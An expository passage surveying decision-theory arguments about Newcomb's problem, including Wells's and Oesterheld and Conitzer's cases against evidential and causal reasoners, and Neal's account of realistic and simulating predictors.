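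Suppose the predictor is always right. If the light is on and the participant buys the box, it must contain the check, because the predictor would have turned the light off for a buyer with the invoice. If the light is on and he takes the box for free, the probability that it contains the check is only two thirds. By Jeffrey's rule, buying is then worth $3,000 and taking the box for free about $2,667. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000. So an evidential reasoner who looks at the light will buy whether it is on or off. Wells shows that this still holds when the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

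Before he looks, the same reasoner hopes he won't buy, because the check is then 50 percent likely whether or not he buys, which makes buying worth −$2,000 and taking the box for free worth $1,000. He foresees that he would buy if he looked, so he pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. On average, he loses $1,000. A causal reasoner pays no fee and takes the box for free whatever the light shows, gaining $1,000 on average. Both have the same chance of finding the check, so Wells concludes that the evidential reasoner is poorer because he chooses badly.

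Wells argues that the evidential reasoner's inability to bind himself in advance to taking the box for free doesn't explain his loss, because the causal reasoner can't bind himself either and still does better.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer despite equal opportunities. According to Weatherson, Ahmed thinks the comparison is unfair because the two reasoners have different evidence when they decide whether to pay, since only one of them expects to buy the box if he looks. Weatherson points out that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If different beliefs made a comparison unfair, the original argument from riches would fail too.

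The result also depends on whom we compare. Suppose that many people look at the light, half of them buy, and the predictor is always right. Their average winnings would be:

| People compared | Those who buy | Those who take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Those who see the light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Those who see the light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Those whose box contains the check | $3,000 | $6,000 |
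| Those whose box contains the invoice | −$7,000 | −$4,000 |

Buyers do better among people who have seen the same light, but worse overall, because the light is off for three quarters of buyers and only one quarter of the others. An evidential reasoner can insist on comparing people with the same evidence, as Erica did with Fred. This is consistent, but it means choosing the act with the best average among people who share his evidence, which is Jeffrey's rule again. So Wells turns the argument from riches against anyone who supports EDT by comparing the overall wealth of each theory's followers, but he doesn't refute someone who accepts Jeffrey's rule for other reasons.

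Weatherson gives another case in which evidential reasoners do worse. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. She publicly plays Up or Down, and a demon then guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, the demon has predicted what she would do for each result. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she plays Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she plays Down | 0 | 0 |
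| Tails, she plays Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she plays Down | 0 | 44 |

She should clearly play Up on heads. If she also plays Up on tails, the demon learns nothing from her move, so he guesses at random and she averages 127. On tails, however, EDT recommends Down. Playing Down is evidence that the demon predicted it, in which case he guesses tails and she gets 44. Playing Up is worth only 34. Followers of EDT therefore average 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up on tails, so its followers average 127, though some other versions agree with EDT here.

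If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, followers of EDT would be the richer group. Yet that payoff is available only on heads, where the two theories agree. Weatherson concludes that arguments based on whose followers end up richer prove too much, and he doesn't treat his own example as a refutation of EDT.

### A sale of boxes

Two-boxers can defend ending up poorer in Newcomb's problem by saying that they take all the money in front of them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where they can't use this defense. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

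Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains $3 with a probability of only 0.25, so he loses money on average:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

By Jeffrey's rule, he should buy nothing.

A causal reasoner holds the contents fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is full with a probability of one half or more. Buying that box seems to be worth at least:

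0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys one. If he recalculates as he deliberates, as in "Death in Damascus", he may end up evenly divided between the boxes, but each will still seem worth at least $0.50 more than its price.

The buyer can't say that the seller gave him a poor opportunity, because at least one box always contains $3 and he could have kept his dollar. A two-boxer can remain satisfied with his choice, but the buyer doesn't, because once he has bought a box, he takes his purchase as evidence and agrees that its contents are worth only $0.75 on average.

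Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a choice that leads to a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday, and he knows that if the sale goes ahead he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would cost nothing. The evidential reasoner in Wells's case likewise pays to avoid a choice that he expects to make later.

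### Objections to the sale

The seller's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causal theorist might make that no one could predict a careful buyer. If she predicts his choice correctly 51 percent of the time, she can put $2.02 instead of $3 in the box she predicts he won't buy. The causal reasoner values at least one box at $1.01 or more and pays a dollar for it, but the box he buys contains about $0.99 on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who knew its code could predict its choices perfectly.

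The buyer could try to escape by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. But CDT never requires this, because it ranks a random choice no higher than the better of the two boxes. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tosses a coin. Tossing would then cause him to lose money, so a causal reasoner would choose a box without tossing and remain predictable.

Another response is that decision theories were never meant for such cases, so it is unfair to test CDT on them. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the sale resembles Newcomb's problem, which philosophers use to argue for CDT. They also want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents.

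A defender might instead accept the loss in the Monday version as an ordinary change of perspective. Before the predictor examines her, a causal reasoner would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, but afterwards she would take both boxes. EDT's advice also changes over time when the boxes are transparent. In those cases, however, the advice changes because the agent has lost her influence over the forecast or has seen what is in the boxes. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. Even if this defense succeeded, it would not explain the expected loss in the original sale, which involves only one decision.

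Revising CDT is more promising, but some revisions don't help. If the buyer may choose only ratifiable options, he has no options left, because deciding on either box makes the other look better, and deciding to buy nothing makes both look full. If on Tuesday he follows the plan he would have chosen on Monday, he avoids paying the $0.20, but this doesn't affect the original sale.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who uses several sets of probabilities, including one that makes box 1 probably empty and another that makes box 2 probably empty, and judges each option by the set that is worst for it. He therefore buys neither box, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better on any probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but a person could accept that verdict, revise CDT in this way,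 and remain a two-boxer.

### From a record to a single choice

A record of winnings shows how much people who make a given choice receive on average. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers already accept these averages and agree that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, so more rounds would only make them more certain of what they agree on. The record can't show what a particular two-boxer would have received if he had taken one box, because that depends on whether we hold the contents of the opaque box fixed.

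The record is more useful to someone the predictor has not yet examined because, as Burgess argued, that person can still influence the forecast by committing to one-boxing.

The record of winnings is also more damaging to a causal reasoner in the sale of boxes than in Newcomb's problem. In 100 typical purchases, 75 buyers lose $1 and 25 gain $2, for a total loss of $25. Before buying, they had valued these purchases at a total gain of at least $50. A causal theorist can reply that their calculations compared options with the contents held fixed and didn't forecast what buyers would win. That reply is enough in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, and its defender doesn't need to know how probable the million is. But buying a particular box is better than keeping the dollar only if that box is full. To justify the purchase, the buyer has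 to rely on a probability of at least one half that it is full, although he knows that only a quarter of the boxes people buy contain any money.

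## Whether the answer depends on how the predictor works

The usual description of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's record but not her method. Some writers think this omission explains the long disagreement, because the right choice depends on the method. Others say that the description does not even determine the probabilities.

### Two ways to factor the probabilities

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. (Benford worked with Newcomb, who told him that he would take one box, since there was no point in fighting "a God-like being".) Let y be the participant's choice and g the predictor's forecast. A one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, writes the joint probability of the two as:

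P(y, g) = P(g|y) · P(y)

The predictor's skill fixes P(g|y), and the participant sets only P(y). If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time and the participant takes one box with probability t, his expected payoff is 900,000t + 101,000(1 − t). This is highest when t is 1, so he should take one box.

A two-boxer, whom they call Realist, thinks he can choose independently of the forecast. He writes:

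P(y, g) = P(y) · P(g)

Now the predictor sets P(g) and the participant sets P(y). If p is the probability that she forecast one-boxing and t is the probability that he takes one box, his expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − t). This is highest when t is 0, so he should take both boxes.

Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the participant takes one box with probability 0.75, whatever the forecast. His choice is then no evidence about the forecast, so the probability that she forecast one-boxing must be the same given either choice. But if she is 90% accurate whichever he chooses, that probability must be 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. The conflict disappears only if he is certain to do one of the acts, because the probability given the other act is then undefined. The same reasoning applies to any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation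 of perfect accuracy a red herring. They conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies the game.

Neal replies that Realist's game discards the main feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers do not need to discard it. Suppose that half of all participants take one box and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time:

| | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing |
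|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A participant who follows Jeffrey's rule divides each entry by its row total, which gives the million a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the act. One who follows the disconnection principle adds up the first column and uses 0.5 for both acts. Both calculations start from the same joint probabilities, so the disagreement does not come from an ambiguity in them.

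In a revised version of their paper, Wolpert and Benford point out that their formulas don't mention time. The formulas would still apply if the predictor made her "forecast" after the choice, or even by watching it. But if she watched the choice and then filled the box, taking one box would cause the million to be there, and even two-boxers would take one box. The joint probabilities could be the same whether she filled the box before or after the choice. The usual description therefore leaves open the process that connects the choice with the money.

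### Mackie's list of mechanisms

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, examines what this process might be. He calls the predictor the seer, and he reduces the prize to $10,000 because he is not sure that winning a million would do a person good. Wikipedia's article on Newcomb's problem summarizes his cases:

| How the predictor succeeds | What the player should do |
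|---|---|
| She removes the prize through a hidden trapdoor if he takes both boxes | Take one box |
| His choice causes her earlier forecast | Take one box |
| She learns from his choices in earlier rounds | Take one box |
| She judges character infallibly, but he can shape his character beforehand | Become a one-boxer |
| She judges character, but he can reliably fool her | Appear to be a one-boxer, then take both |
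| She hypnotizes players into matching the contents of the box | He has no real choice |
| She judges character infallibly, and his is already fixed | He has no real choice |
| She has been lucky | Take both boxes |
| She uses hypnosis or psychology that a few players can defeat | Take both boxes |

The first three cases are uncontroversial because the choice affects the money. Leslie (1991) likewise thinks there would be no paradox if people knew that one-boxing caused the forecast backwards in time.

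According to Neal, Mackie concluded that no conceivable situation meets every condition that people naturally read into the problem. That is plausible if the conditions include near-perfect accuracy, a free choice and no influence on the box, but less so if the predictor only has to be accurate enough for the two principles to conflict, which requires an accuracy just above 0.5005.

If the predictor is infallible, two of the four outcomes are impossible. The participant gets $1,000,000 if he takes one box and $1,000 if he takes both. By the disconnection principle, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more, but only because the calculation gives weight to outcomes he is certain won't occur, as it did when Suzie considered Bet 1. According to Wikipedia's article, Nozick defended one-boxing when the predictor is infallible and two-boxing in all other cases, so on his view even a tiny chance of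 error reverses the right choice. Leslie reports that many people agree, while others would take one box even if the predictor were wrong 15 percent of the time.

Gary Drescher defends one-boxing in a deterministic world by comparing the participant to a pedestrian. A sensible pedestrian crosses only when the road is clear, so her decision to cross is correlated with safety even though it does not affect the traffic. The comparison is weak because the pedestrian looks at the traffic first, which explains the correlation, whereas a Newcomb participant cannot see what is in the box. Neal sets aside the infallible predictor because he doubts that one is possible and does not see how a participant could be certain of having met one.

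### A predictor that someone could build

Neal's August 2026 paper takes up Bermúdez's challenge to describe a Newcomb problem that a real person could face. Neal's predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts and crude measurements. For example, she might record whether a participant was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 centimeters tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimeters. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories. The facts don't all have to influence the choice, since height might help the predictor only because it indicates a person's sex.

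The predictor needs to know how many people in each category take one box. Hypothetical questions would be unreliable, so Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor who gathers data as follows:

1. She recruits people from each category and tells them that they face a real Newcomb problem with some stated accuracy.
2. She fakes her record, perhaps by bribing others to say that she predicted their choices correctly.
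3. She counts how many people in each category take one box.
4. She works out whether these figures would let her achieve the accuracy she claimed. If not, she repeats the process with new recruits and a lower claim.

Once the claimed accuracy matches what she can achieve, she can run the real game, and the participants' beliefs about her accuracy will be true.

Neal gives an example with two categories of people. The first contains 80 percent of the population, and 5 percent of its members take one box. The second contains the other 20 percent, and 55 percent of its members take one box. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, she correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, she forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9 percent of people in the first. She then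 correctly predicts 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers. By Jeffrey's rule, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody has built such a predictor. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The program did not exist. 65 percent of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 percent of one-boxers and 71 percent of two-boxers. Neal notes that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, since they chose the rule to fit the same 40 people. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Still, the two principles would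 conflict even with a much less accurate predictor.

### What the participant may know

A participant who knows her category and how the predictor treats it no longer faces a Newcomb problem, because she knows the probability that the box is full before she chooses. Her choice adds no evidence, and by either principle she should take both boxes. Neal finds this flaw in Viger and colleagues' example of the philosophy student who takes both boxes. The predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy, and she knows that nearly all her classmates take both boxes, so she can work out that the box is empty.

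If the participant does not know her category, the problem remains. Few people know their brain volume or which variants of a gene they have, so a predictor could use categories like these. The problem remains even if she knows how the predictor treats every category, because her choice is still evidence about which one she belongs to.

She may also know her category but not how its members usually choose. Her own choice is then evidence about people like her, and so about the forecast. Neal supposes that there are two categories, that she starts with no idea how common one-boxing is in either, and that she learns the predictor is right 70 percent of the time. If the categories are equally large, she should expect the forecast to be right with probability 0.7 whichever act she chooses. If they contain 80 and 20 percent of the population, the probability is about 0.72 for someone in the larger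 category and 0.63 for someone in the smaller one. By Jeffrey's rule, she should still take one box whichever category she is in.

Private knowledge is a greater difficulty, because a participant might think of an unusual argument for two-boxing while she deliberates and doubt that statistics about her category apply to her. Neal shows that private knowledge doesn't always raise this doubt, for instance when she has no idea which choice it makes more likely. The predictor can also keep her categories secret. Neal admits that whether real people would remain convinced is an empirical question, but his argument requires only that readers can imagine the situation without anything fantastic in it.

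### The same forecast for everyone

Neal thinks a participant facing this predictor should take both boxes. He starts with simpler cases, the first of which is a modified smoking example. Suppose everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion which causes cancer also affects how people make decisions. People with the lesion tend to follow CDT and smoke, and people without it tend to abstain. No urge can then reveal the lesion to a person before he decides, so the tickle defense does not apply.

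Eells and Ahmed both rejected this kind of case. Eells assumed that rational people all use the same decision rule. Neal answers that careful people have long disagreed about decision theory, as the debate over Newcomb's problem shows, so some of them must be making mistakes. He asks the reader to imagine noticing that people who seem rational get cancer more often than people who don't seem rational. It would be strange to start acting irrationally to avoid cancer. A consistent follower of Jeffrey's rule might disagree, but in Neal's example he no longer has the usual reason for smoking.

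Next, Neal describes an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for the whole population. She estimates the share of people who would take one box. If it is more than half, she puts the million in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise she leaves them all empty. Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto, and a participant knows that 80 percent of them would make the same choice but not which choice it is. At first he thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If he regards himself as typical, his choice is evidence about the majority:

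P(most take one box | he takes one) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By Jeffrey's rule, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Yet the predictor hasn't examined the person choosing. If most people in a city would take one box, one-boxers there get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,001,000. If most would take both, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers $1,000. Two-boxers are always richer than one-boxers in the same city, so Neal concludes that the argument from riches does not work here.

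A one-boxer can restore that argument by comparing people across many cities. If half the cities have a one-boxing majority of 80 percent and half have a two-boxing majority of the same size, one-boxers average $800,000 overall and two-boxers $201,000. The same dispute over comparison groups arose in Wells's case. But the one-boxer's comparison is harder to defend as a guide to choice in the impersonal version, because the participant knows he lives in only one city and cannot change what its other residents do.

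Neal then returns to the predictor who uses categories. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who eat different food, attend different churches and have read different books. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and she is right 80 percent of the time. Many common causes could connect a participant's choice with her forecast, and the participant doesn't know which ones do. Neal thinks that a participant who knew them all would clearly do best to take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the causes are, a participant who doesn't know them should also take both.

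Ahmed rejects a similar argument from John Pollock, in which the participant can take a test for the gene that explains the forecast. His choice is evidence about the money only before the test, so Ahmed thinks it can be rational to take one box beforehand and both boxes afterwards. Neal's last step works only if losing this evidence makes no difference to what the participant should do, which a follower of the backtracking principle denies. The detail about the town answers people who distrust the problem because they cannot picture how the predictor works, but it adds little against those who already accept a common cause and still take one box.

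### Simulating the chooser

Statistics about categories of people cannot predict everyone's choice. A participant's choice may depend on whether she recalls an old memory or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal argues that to reach an accuracy of 0.9999, the predictor would have to measure the participant's brain in detail and simulate her thoughts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues similarly in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. To foresee such a choice reliably, a predictor would need so much information about the person that the predictor would in effect have a copy of her.

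Nobody knows whether this is possible. Under classical physics, a sufficiently precise measurement would be enough. Quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly without disturbing it, so the simulation could not be perfect. It might still be good enough if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain. Neal expects that for some people even a good simulation would often choose differently. (An AI participant on a digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but he treats that as a separate problem.)

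If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the person in front of the boxes or the simulation that the predictor ran earlier. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. The table shows how much money the real person receives in each case:

| | Chooser is real, box is full | Chooser is real, box is empty | Chooser is simulated, real person takes one | Chooser is simulated, real person takes both |
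|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 if she is real, and one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 if she is simulated. Neither act dominates. By the disconnection principle, she holds fixed whether she is real and what the other version of her does. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, the advantage of one-boxing is:

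0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So the disconnection principle itself recommends taking one box, and the calculation does not require the choice to influence the past. The result does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. Any probability of being simulated above about 0.001 is enough, so the chooser need not think that she is as likely to be simulated as real.

Jeffrey's rule gives an advantage of $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, or about $998,900 if the predictor is right 99.99 percent of the time. This advantage is about twice as large because the chooser also takes her act as evidence of what the other version of her does. Neal finds that a participant may do best to choose at random if the predictor instead runs several imperfect simulations.

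### What the simulation argument assumes

The argument relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Neal had already stated this assumption in his 2006 paper *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. If functionalism is false and the simulation has no experiences, a participant who knows she is conscious also knows she is real. Neal thinks she should then treat the predictor like one who uses categories, and take both boxes. An accurate simulation would have reasoned the same way and reached the same answer, so she would almost certainly find the opaque box empty.

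The argument also assumes that a simulated chooser cares what happens to the real person. If she cared only about herself, her choice would make no difference to her when she is simulated, because the predictor would presumably end the simulation soon afterwards. She should then choose as if she were real, and by the disconnection principle she should take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the two are so alike and neither knows which one she is.

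One might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser isn't sure that the predictor has already filled the box. Neal accepts that the rules can be read as requiring this certainty, but says that no predictor in a genuine Newcomb problem could then be nearly perfect.

Neal leaves aside the less clear case of a participant who knows only the predictor's record. Suppose she thinks there is a small chance that a conscious simulation of her exists and that, if it does, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. One-boxing then has the higher expected utility under the disconnection principle if that chance is above about 0.2 percent. A causal decision theorist who is told only that the predictor is almost always right may therefore have reason to take one box, unless she can almost rule out simulation.

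Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing without assuming anything about consciousness, because it treats the simulation's output and the participant's act as results of the same procedure. Neal's argument requires a stronger assumption about minds, but it avoids having to reason about a function returning something other than what it actually returns. His answer also differs from functional decision theory's in the categories case, where the predictor runs no copy of the participant's reasoning and Neal takes both boxes. He rejects Spohn's suggestion that such a participant has in effect decided before the forecast, because people can change their minds.

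### Newcomb insurance

Neal ends with Newcomb insurance, a variant from Ahmed's 2014 book in which the participant makes more than one decision. In a simple case of this kind, he chooses his boxes and then, before he opens them, bets on the forecast. A bet that the predictor was right wins $1,000 if she was and loses $3,000 if she wasn't. A bet that she was wrong wins $3,000 or loses $1,000. If she is right 90 percent of the time, the first bet is worth $600 on average and the second −$600, so he should bet that she was right. Two of his possible plans compare as follows:

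| | Forecast one-boxing | Forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes, bet that she was right | $998,000 | $2,000 |
| Take one box, bet that she was wrong | $999,000 | $3,000 |

A two-boxer who learns of the bet only after choosing will follow the first plan, even though the second pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. One-boxers can use this result against the claim that only they give up money.

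If he knows about the bet from the start, the first decision changes too. He expects to bet that she was right whichever boxes he takes. If she predicted one-boxing, he gets $1,001,000 by one-boxing and $998,000 by two-boxing. If she predicted two-boxing, he loses $3,000 by one-boxing and gains $2,000 by two-boxing. Two-boxing therefore no longer dominates. By the disconnection principle, one-boxing is better if the probability that she predicted one-boxing is above 0.625, and that probability changes as he becomes more confident of either choice.

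Neal argues that only a predictor who simulates thoughts could create the insurance problem. His claim is most plausible when everyone knows about the bet beforehand, because an experimenter needs no new forecasting skill to surprise one participant with a bet. He also argues that when the bet is known beforehand, causal reasoning can leave a participant choosing in effect at random, and statistics about categories could not predict such a choice. He finds that CDT's advice may be unstable when the predictor simulates thoughts, but he thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.
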